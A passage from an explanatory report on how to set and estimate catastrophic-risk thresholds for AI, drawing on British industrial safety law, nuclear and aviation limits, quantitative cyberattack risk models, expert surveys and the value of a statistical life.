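HSE has been less consistent. Its *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that decisions about the cost of precautions should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But the withdrawn guidance for inspectors cited research that had cast doubt on mathematical formulas for aversion, and favoured the plain expected number of deaths. The objection to aversion is that a regulator who gives extra weight to rare disasters may neglect cheaper ways to save more people from common ones. This objection is weaker for AI than for a chemical works, because an attack that killed a million people could also destroy the hospitals, supply chains and institutions that a country needs to recover, and a count of immediate deaths omits those losses.

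### As low as reasonably practicable

A British company that keeps its risk below the limit still has to reduce it further if it reasonably can. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be justified.

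HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through a more realistic case. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40 and injure another 300 less severely. The chance of an explosion is one in 100,000 per year, and the plant has 25 years left to run. HSE puts a price on each death and injury (about £1.34 million per death, in 2003 values) and multiplies the total by the chance of an explosion during those 25 years, which gives £9,283. HSE then allows for gross disproportion by multiplying this by as much as ten, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the danger. The company cannot use such a calculation to avoid established good practice or to justify an intolerable risk.

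The same duty would change how a risk threshold works for AI. If a law only prohibited models with more than a one-in-5,000 yearly chance of killing 50 people, a developer whose model had a one-in-6,000 chance would have no legal reason to adopt a cheap safeguard that cut it to one in 60,000. The British rule would require the safeguard, and the developer would also gain less from an estimate just below the limit. But HSE inspectors mostly judge what is reasonably practicable by comparing a site with recognised good practice, and little such practice exists for a new technology.

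The two countries are also diverging on this principle. HSE announced in 2025 that it was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of its framework. In the United States, Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reported that the NRC wanted to remove "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of this principle, from its radiation rules while keeping the specific exposure limits.

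### Limits for reactors and aircraft

The NRC's 1986 safety goals define a reactor's acceptable risk relative to the risks people already face. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If Americans have a one-in-2,000 chance per year of dying in an accident, the first goal allows a reactor to add one in two million.

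Nobody can observe a risk that small, so engineers work with events that would come before the harm. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the American limits as one in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the reactor's core and one in a million for a large release of radioactive material. In 1980, the advisory committee had already proposed one in 10,000 as a goal for the melting of fuel. It doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple simultaneous failures were so hard to analyse. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance that a melted core would lead to a large release. The limits on AI capabilities that Koessler and colleagues recommend also replace a distant harm with an earlier event that people can test for. But AI researchers have no work linking test scores to deaths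 that compares with the decades nuclear engineers have spent estimating how often a damaged core leads to deaths, starting with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

The NRC's statement of safety goals "was not a regulation", according to a later NRC policy paper, although it influenced decisions such as whether existing plants needed upgrades. Behrens and Özcan therefore overstate the goals' legal force when they write that the NRC requires operators to demonstrate that they meet these limits. In *SECY-89-102*, the Commission's secretary explained to the staff that the Commission wanted to define a level of safety it considered "safe enough" (Chilk, 1990). The regulator mainly used the goals to help judge its own rules.

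The best-known threshold comes from aviation. In 1988 guidance cited by Koessler and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration set a maximum probability of one in a billion per flight hour for any failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. According to European certification guidance, regulators derived this figure from the safety record of airliners, which had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents were caused by failures of the aircraft's own systems, so regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one accident of this kind per ten million hours. They arbitrarily assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible failures that could cause one, and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

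The one-in-a-billion limit is one hundredth of a larger limit, and the regulator has to know roughly how many parts the larger limit is divided into. The regulator also relies on manufacturers to classify their failures correctly, which Boeing did not do with the 737 MAX.

### Dividing a limit among AI developers

An AI regulator would face the same problem of division, because several companies can each contribute to the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose that a government adopts the British figure and requires every developer to keep the yearly chance that its models cause 50 deaths in one incident below one in 5,000. Ten developers comply, and each has a chance of one in 10,000, half the limit. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes such a disaster is:

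1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10 ≈ 0.001

The public therefore faces a one-in-1,000 chance per year, which is five times the limit that every company has met.

Whether this is a failure depends on whether the government meant the limit to cover each developer or the whole industry. HSE's criterion applies to each site separately, so Britain accepts that the combined risk from many sites will exceed it. But most people live near few chemical works, whereas an attack planned with any of the ten developers' models could harm anyone. A limit for the whole industry therefore makes more sense for AI.

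The calculation also assumes that the ten risks are separate. If the danger comes from one terrorist group that could use any of the ten models equally well, removing one model changes little, and adding the ten figures counts the same attack several times. The combined chance might then be close to one in 10,000. But it would be hard to divide that risk among the developers, since each could truthfully say that the group would have used another model instead.

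If the government wanted to keep the whole industry below one in 5,000, it could give each of the ten companies an equal share of one in 50,000. All ten would then be breaking the rule, and an eleventh company would reduce every share to one in 55,000, even if the first ten had changed nothing. Shares in proportion to the number of users would avoid penalising a small company for existing, but they would allow the largest developers the most risk. The government could also reserve part of the limit for newcomers, though it would have to guess how many there will be. All of these schemes would require somebody to add up competing companies' estimates, which is only possible if the companies calculate them in the same way.

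A limit on each model would be easier to enforce than a limit on each developer, but it would let total risk grow with the number of models. A company that released twelve models in a year, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in that year, would comply with a limit of one in 5,000 per model. The chance that at least one of them would cause a catastrophe that year would be about one in 830 if the risks were independent.

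### Choosing the period

A yearly limit can hide short periods of much greater danger because it averages risk over the year. NRC (1998) acknowledges that risk can be substantially higher during some temporary reactor states, and the staff considered whether those states needed their own safety goal. A new AI model could follow a similar pattern. If its chance of causing a catastrophe in the first year is one in 10,000, and half of that risk falls in the first two weeks, before the developer has repaired safeguards that users quickly break, the risk during those weeks is equivalent to about one in 770 per year.

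The right period also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can reconsider every year and switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, it can't recall the copies, so a limit on the first year's risk would ignore most of the time in which someone could misuse them. A limit on the total risk over, say, twenty years would cover later misuse, but it would require forecasting how attackers and defences will change over that time.

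### Benefits, costs and uncertainty

Koessler and colleagues argue that whoever sets a limit for AI must first choose which kinds of harm it covers, and then decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to consider the cost of safety measures, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these.

The American nuclear committee accounted for benefits by comparing nuclear and coal plants that produce the same amount of electricity. It started from an estimate that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours. For the same output from a nuclear plant, it proposed a maximum of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. An AI model has no single product comparable to a kilowatt-hour, and its benefits may go to different people from those it endangers. The FRONTIER Act would let large expected benefits justify a larger risk without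 any fixed ceiling, whereas HSE's unacceptable region sets a ceiling that benefits normally can't raise.

The cost of avoiding a risk also affects the limit. HSE advises against building most new housing near a chemical plant if the risk of death to a typical resident would exceed ten in a million per year, which is ten times stricter than its general limit for the public. It uses the stricter limit because refusing permission for new houses is relatively cheap, while making an existing site safer can be very expensive. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could apply a stricter limit to a model before its release than to one that businesses and hospitals already depend on. A developer that had just spent a billion dollars on training would object that holding back the model is expensive too.

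Uncertainty can decide whether a model passes, even if everybody agrees on the evidence. If analysts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 50,000, but think the true figure could plausibly be fifty times higher or lower, their 95 percent range runs from one in 1,000 to one in 2.5 million. The central estimate is ten times below a limit of one in 5,000, but the top of the range is five times above it. If the possibilities follow the usual lognormal curve, their average is about one in 6,800, which is higher than the central estimate because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it.

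So the model passes easily on the central estimate, narrowly on the average and not at all on the cautious reading. A limit has to specify which of these counts. If it uses the average, greater uncertainty can push a model over the limit. With a range of seventy times in each direction, the same central estimate gives an average of about one in 4,800. Counting uncertainty against the model is right for public safety, but it also rewards a developer for overstating its confidence.

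### Proposals for AI

Research on AI risk thresholds has so far produced more advice on how to choose a limit than actual limits. Koessler and colleagues mention a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon, but only as an example of the risk a company might be accepting when it deploys a model. If that means one in 10,000 per year, and if one in five such acquisitions led to an attack that killed at least 50 people, the chance of such an attack would be one in 50,000 per year. The risk from one developer would then be a tenth of the British limit, and the combined risk from ten developers with independent risks of that size would be almost exactly at the limit.

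The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley addressed the promises from Seoul in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which advises developers to leave wide safety margins while estimates are so uncertain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that researchers from the same center helped to write, compares two proposals. One estimates risk scenario by scenario, and the other sets thresholds using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. In a cyberattack, for example, the chance of stealing data depends on whether the attacker has first broken into the network. An analyst could use such a diagram to work back from a risk limit to a capability threshold, but people would still have to set the limit by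 deciding how much risk they are willing to bear.

Jackson and colleagues also describe a tradition that avoids probabilities. Treaties ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines outright, on the view that some risks are intolerable at any level. An AI law could likewise ban particular kinds of model, but allowing any others would still mean accepting some chance of catastrophe, whether or not the law put a number on it.

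There is also disagreement about who should choose the number. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice, and Behrens and Özcan find that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, while companies have to show that they meet the standard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has recently given companies a larger role. Under its new licensing rule, Part 53, applicants propose their own overall risk measures and targets, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear*. AI developers similarly write their own acceptance criteria under the European Code of Practice. However, a reactor needs a licence before it can operate, so the NRC can reject a target it finds too lenient before anyone is exposed to the risk.

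## Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

A limit such as one in 5,000 per year works only if somebody can estimate whether a model's risk exceeds it. Car insurers estimate accident rates by counting accidents, but no AI model is known to have caused a disaster large enough to meet SB 53's definition. Analysts therefore build risk models, which break a catastrophe into steps whose probabilities can be estimated separately.

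*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which maps the causal path from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to that path. Both are needed, because nobody can weigh a risk against its costs and benefits without an estimate, and estimates made without scenarios are likely to miss whole kinds of harm. A model's score on a capability test is only an input to the estimate.

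### A cyberattack, step by step

The figures in this example are illustrative and don't describe any real criminals or AI model. In the example, a criminal group breaks into a large company's network and causes more than $1 billion of damage.

| Illustrative quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 4 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 1% |
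| Share of successes that cost more than $1 billion | 2% | 2% |
| Expected disasters per year | 0.004 | 0.016 |

Without AI, the 20 groups make 40 attempts a year, of which 0.2 succeed on average, and 2 percent of those successes are disasters:

20 × 2 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.004

A frequency of 0.004 disasters per year is one disaster every 250 years. If an AI model doubles both the number of attempts and their chance of success, the frequency quadruples to 0.016 per year, or one disaster about every 62 years. The model's marginal risk is the difference, 0.012 per year.

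The 0.5 percent comes from multiplying the chances of four steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose the attackers have a 20 percent chance of getting into the network, a 25 percent chance of gaining administrator access, a 20 percent chance of spreading undetected, and a 50 percent chance of locking or stealing the data that matter. If an AI model raised each chance by a fifth (from 20 to 24 percent, for instance), the whole attack would become about twice as likely to succeed. Someone who tested just one of these abilities would see only a modest improvement.

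An analyst has to judge how finely to divide an attack into steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test. But an expert who estimates a large step, such as a state's chance of getting into a network, can allow for every way in, including ones that nobody has written down. If the analyst divides that step into particular methods, the estimate leaves out any method not listed. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate small steps, so the combined figure may not describe any coherent attack.

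The analyst doesn't know any of these quantities exactly, so she next replaces each single figure with a range. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that the number of groups and the number of attempts are each within a factor of two of her central figure, and that the other two quantities are each within a factor of five. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each quantity, multiplies the four values, records the answer and repeats this thousands of times. If the four quantities are independent and follow lognormal curves, 90 percent of the answers without AI fall between about one in 3,000 and one in 21 per year. The few very high answers raise their average to about 0.012, three times the 0.004 in the table.

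The range depends heavily on the assumption that the four quantities are independent. An analyst who underestimates how competent criminals are may set all four figures too low. If the four quantities always rise and fall together, the range widens to between one in 25,000 and 0.4 per year, even though the central figures stay the same. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies.

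### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Safety engineers usually draw these calculations as diagrams. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to its causes, which it joins with "and" and "or". Suppose the attackers can get into the network through a deceptive email, which works 12 percent of the time, or through a flaw in the company's public software, which works 9 percent of the time. If they can try both, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

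0.12 + 0.09 − (0.12 × 0.09) ≈ 0.20

If the attackers only have time to try one option, their best chance of success is 12 percent. When they need two things to go right, the analyst multiplies the two probabilities.

An event tree starts with an event, such as an employee opening a phishing email, and branches wherever a defence might work or fail. One branch might end with the company locking the attackers out within an hour, and another with a shutdown that costs a billion dollars. Event trees are useful for finding all the outcomes of one mishap, whereas a fault tree starts from a disaster and is used to find all its causes.

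A Bayesian network can include a model's test score among its linked causes. If better programming skill helps attackers both break in and spread, the network can make both probabilities depend on the score, so they rise together. Analysts can also update the network after a new test or incident. But Jackson and colleagues warn that large networks are difficult to compute and that well-calibrated figures for them are hard to get from experts.

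### Turning test scores into probabilities

No formula converts a test score into a criminal's chance of success, so researchers ask specialists to estimate it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) pilots this method on the creation and deployment of malicious software, one step of an attack on a large American company. Professional forecasters had already put the chance of success without AI at 25 percent.

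The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The times for the five tasks ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the researchers asked the experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed if that task was the hardest one their AI model could solve. The experts had 15 minutes per task to write down an estimate, discuss it with their group and revise it.

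The researchers concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent, and that a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent. Only seven experts estimated every task, and the researchers excluded two of them for misreading the question.

Much of the width of that second range came from a disagreement between the two groups of experts. For the fourth task, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, three experts in one group settled on 55 to 60 percent, and two in the other settled on 33 percent. The more worried group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model this able would help them a lot. The other group replied that puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real malicious software has to handle many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a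 model well. Both groups had seen the same test result, and a more precise score would not have settled the argument. If experts disagreed this much on each of four steps, their estimates for the whole attack would differ almost tenfold.

The wording of the question also caused problems. Participants wanted to know how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or just once. Some also felt drawn towards higher answers because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues recommend more detailed scenarios and tests that more closely resemble real attacks, including trials that compare people working with and without AI.

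### SaferAI's nine cyber models

The most detailed public attempt to calculate AI risk comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, and its collaborators. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., December 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. The attackers range from amateurs who send deceptive emails to states that spy on governments and defence companies.

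Each model has four main factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The researchers divided the chance of success into steps based on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 "tactics". They estimated a baseline for each factor from incident reports, police and government data, and figures from security companies. Data on the chance of success are especially scarce because attackers rarely publicise their failures.

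A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues report testing whether such a review can catch mistakes. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities that one reviewer received, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person, and the false figures may have been easier to spot than an honest error.

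To estimate how much AI would change these factors, the researchers used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on only one of the nine models, which concerns ransomware attacks on small companies. It has ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to answer 50 questions. For each question, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. Then they discussed their answers and estimated again.

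For the other eight models, the researchers replaced the human panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, which they instructed to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. Each run of the simulation then drew all the factors from a single expert, so that a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates were used together.

AI as capable as the best systems in October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine models. The largest increase was for amateurs sending deceptive emails, because AI could already help them research their victims and write convincing messages. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both test sets. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across all the models.

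In the other two models, on spying by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, today's AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. According to the simulated experts, current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some of the extreme values that had raised the baseline average. Similarly, if an analyst in the illustrative example replaced her wide range with a narrow one around 0.004, the average would fall by about two thirds, even though neither her central estimate nor the danger from the criminals had changed.

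Only the ransomware model for small companies has estimates from both the human and the simulated panels. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Combined, these differences made the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk more than ten times the simulated panel's in some cases. A developer who was free to choose between the panels could therefore report a lower risk by using the simulated one.

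Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Their models may overstate the risk because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, as if its safeguards had failed, and that defenders don't improve in response. The models may also understate the risk because they omit entirely new kinds of attack and may not capture rare, extreme losses.

The results are also in expected dollars of damage per year, which doesn't show how likely a single attack is to exceed the damage figure in SB 53. An expected loss of $20 million a year could come from a hundred attacks a year that cost $200,000 each, or from a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a single attack that costs $20 billion. Only the $20 billion attack would exceed that figure. The researchers acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of exceeding a given loss, and suggest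 modelling extreme losses separately.

### Estimating a risk or setting a threshold

SaferAI's models use the scenario-based approach, which calculates risk from what an AI model can do. Jackson and colleagues compare this approach with threshold setting, which starts from an acceptable risk and works back to a capability threshold. Both approaches can use Bayesian networks.

The illustrative cyberattack can be used for both. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add one in 1,000 per year to the baseline of 0.004, for a total of 0.005. If the criminals still make 40 attempts and 2 percent of successes are disasters, the chance of success can rise to:

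0.005 / (40 × 0.02) = 0.00625

Criminals may therefore succeed in 0.625 percent of attempts, up from 0.5 percent. The analyst would then ask experts which test result implies that much improvement, and the regulator could use that result as the capability threshold.

However, AI could also use up the whole allowance by raising the number of attempts from 40 to 50, even if no attempt became more likely to succeed. A threshold based only on hacking skill would not detect this. Setting a threshold also requires the same expert judgements as estimating a risk. If the two groups in the pilot study each had to choose a threshold, the more worried group would probably set it at an easier task.

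After their workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues conclude that there is still no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. This lack of consensus is a problem for Europe's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to use "state of the art" methods but does not define the term. Another approach they describe sorts risks into broad bands, each of which can cover an order of magnitude, instead of estimating precise probabilities. Bands better reflect how little anyone knows, but a band from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would include both models that exceed a limit of one in 5,000 and models that meet it.

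### Surveys of experts

Researchers can also skip most of the steps and ask experts how likely a catastrophe is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then reconsider. For each of 24 kinds of risk, the experts estimated how severe the harm would be over the next five years by dividing their probability among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

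A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing one. The average estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5 percent, or about 4.7 percent per year if the risk stays constant. Even with practical safety measures, the panel put every risk above 5 percent.

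The average of 21.5 percent has a 95 percent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent. This interval shows how precisely the panel's average was measured, not how much the experts disagreed. A panel split evenly between estimates of 1 percent and 42 percent would also average 21.5 percent, and with enough people the interval around that average could be narrow.

The answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. If 18 independent risks each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 85 percent, which few of the experts are likely to believe. This is partly because the categories overlap. For example, an attack with a biological weapon designed by AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The experts may also have had very different events in mind, since a financial loss of $100 billion is a much smaller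 disaster than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a narrower risk, the yearly chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell back to 0.4 percent if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

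This question is easier to interpret than the one in the Delphi study because it specifies one kind of event, a number of deaths and a test result. But the answers are still opinions, and the median doesn't show how widely they differ. The answers are also a problem for anyone who wants to adopt the British limit. Even without the improvement in AI, the median estimate for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is 15 times one in 5,000, the limit for an industrial accident that kills 50.

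### Why the estimates can hardly be checked

A regulator might hope to learn from experience which estimates are right, but a rare event provides very little experience. If disasters happen at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). The highest rate that still gives a 5 percent chance of such a clean record satisfies:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

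After n years without a disaster, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that the annual rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate below one in 5,000 per year would take about 15,000 such years. Four such years, roughly the time since the release of ChatGPT, would only rule out rates above about 0.75 per year.

Four years without a disaster also do little to settle a dispute over the risk. In the earlier example of a hearing over a suspended model, the government adviser put the risk at 2 percent per year and the developer put it at 0.01 percent. Suppose a judge initially considered the two estimates equally credible. Four years without a disaster had a 92 percent probability under the adviser's estimate and almost 100 percent under the developer's, so the judge should now favour the developer by only 52 to 48. A disaster in the fifth year would shift the odds about two hundredfold towards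 the adviser, but too late for the estimate to help prevent it.

The calculation overstates how much a clean record can show, because it assumes that the danger stays the same. AI developers release new models every few months, so a clean record mostly shows that older and weaker models did not cause a disaster. Biological weapons have a longer history, and Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the risk, but that limit is loose. Even fifty years without a human-caused epidemic of the size in the Forecasting Research Institute's study would only show that the rate was below 6 percent per year, which is four times the median expert's higher estimate.

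Parts of an estimate are easier to check than the whole. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase the damage from ransomware tenfold, a few years of crime data could prove it wrong. Banks check their forecasts of daily losses against actual losses, and trials of uplift can replace some guesses with measurements. Most experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030, but a test soon found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already had. They badly underestimated the speed of progress, although this does not show whether the 1.5 percent estimate is too high or too low.

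### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the risk of a disaster before they had seen one. The NRC published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975, and Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, estimated a reactor's chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per year. The study's summary compared the danger to the public with that from falling meteorites.

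A fire had already exposed a weakness in this kind of calculation. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire disabled many of the plant's safety systems at the same time. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 10,000. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that a fire destroys both, the chance of losing both is about eleven times as high.

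In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study for the NRC. The group praised the method and recommended that regulators use it more. But it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it found that their margins of error were greatly understated. It pointed to poor data, questionable statistics and the difficulty of accounting for failures with a shared cause. In January 1979, two months before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and stopped treating the overall estimate of risk as reliable.

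That accident did not refute the study, which had correctly emphasised small leaks and human error. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and suffered five major core melts, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 2,900 reactor-years, or seven times the study's estimate. The comparison is rough, because the study examined two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so one could also count three accidents instead of five, which gives about one per 4,800 reactor-years.

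Even this crude check required hundreds of reactors and several decades. Nuclear engineers also had physical systems with known parts, and records of how often pumps and valves failed. Jackson and colleagues explain that the classical method assumes analysts can identify most failures in advance, which they cannot do for an AI model that people use for almost anything. If experts could greatly understate their uncertainty about reactors, a narrow range for an AI model's risk deserves considerable suspicion.

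### Harms nobody has listed

A risk model can only add up the scenarios that somebody has thought of. SaferAI's method, for example, allows 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, from which the researchers chose nine. They can list the 551 they left out, but not the dangers that nobody has thought of.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) treats this as the central limitation of current work on catastrophic AI risk. It divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on past disasters neglect the other two kinds, a habit the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

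They illustrate it with a standard insurance formula, in which total losses over a period are the sum of the losses from each event:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, and each Z is the cost of one of them. An insurer who knows how often disasters happen and how their costs vary can calculate the probability of any total cost. But the insurer cannot describe how the costs vary without some idea of what the disasters might be.

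Their remedy builds on an exercise from the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which already requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario specified a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, the amount of radioactive caesium in it, and the speed and direction of the wind. Insurers had to work out what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

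Carpenter and colleagues propose a permanent version for AI. One team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including what causes each one and what might prevent it. A separate, independent team of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process, gradually reducing the number of disasters that nobody has imagined. The researchers argue that this could also reduce excessive fear, because a frightening idea may look much less likely once somebody has to spell out every step.

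In their mathematical model, this process gives better estimates than relying on past events, under what they consider reasonable assumptions about the cost of writing and assessing scenarios. Its performance in practice is harder to predict, because the underwriters would face the same shortage of evidence as the cybersecurity experts and would still have to guess how much risk remained in scenarios nobody had written. Detailed scenarios can also mislead. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a specific story more probable than a general one that includes it. An underwriter who reads a vivid account of one attack on a power grid might therefore give it a higher probability than she would have given all power grid attacks combined.

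## Putting a value on deaths, injuries and damage

SB 53's definition puts harm to more than 50 people on a par with more than $1 billion of property damage. Comparing the two requires an exchange rate between lives and money, so estimating severity takes more than counting deaths and adding up repair bills. The FRONTIER Act's outside assessors would also need such a rate, because they would have to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. American agencies have used one for decades to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost.

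### The value of a statistical life

The agencies' rate is the value of a statistical life, which prices small reductions in many people's risk of death as an amount per death avoided. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives the example of someone who would pay $1,000 to reduce her annual risk of death by one in 10,000. If 10,000 people each paid that much, they would spend $10 million in total and on average one fewer of them would die that year, so the value is $10 million. This doesn't mean that any of them would accept $10 million to die.

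Economists mostly use wages to estimate the value of preventing a death. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death and pays $1,400 more a year. For every 10,000 workers who take the riskier job, one extra death is expected each year and the extra pay totals $14 million, so the implied value is $14 million per death. Real jobs differ in many ways, so researchers need statistical models to isolate the effect of danger on pay. They also have to assume that workers know how dangerous their jobs are.

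Other researchers ask people what they would pay for safety. A survey can describe the risk exactly, but people's answers often don't rise in proportion to it. Someone might offer $500 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death and only $700 to avoid a risk five times as large. The first answer implies $5 million per death and the second $1.4 million.

On the advice of a panel of economists, the Department of Transportation used only wage studies for the value it adopted in 2013. It found 15 studies based on a complete count of deaths at work, discarded six and averaged the other nine, which gave $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. Two of the discarded studies had estimates of about $22 million and $36 million, which the department considered implausibly high. Averaging all twelve studies that gave an overall estimate would have given about $12.4 million, so the exclusions lowered the value by about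 a quarter, though they may well have been right.

Viscusi's *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life* found that selective publication distorts the estimates, and does so much more if analysts keep only the "best" estimates from each study. After he corrected for this distortion across all the reported estimates, the mean was $8.1 million.

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, now values a statistical life at $14.2 million. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses almost the same central value, $14.1 million, according to *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026). HHS also has a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million, so an analyst could more than triple the estimated cost of a disaster's deaths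 by using the high value instead of the low one.

Agencies also have to decide whether all deaths count equally. The Department of Transportation uses one value for everyone, regardless of age or income. The Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate, but withdrew it in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. HHS also has a value for a single year of life, which is $611,000 if analysts discount future years at 3 percent. If a cyberattack on hospitals killed 60 patients who would each have lived another ten years, the deaths would be valued at about $850 million using the value per life, but about $310 million using the value per year.

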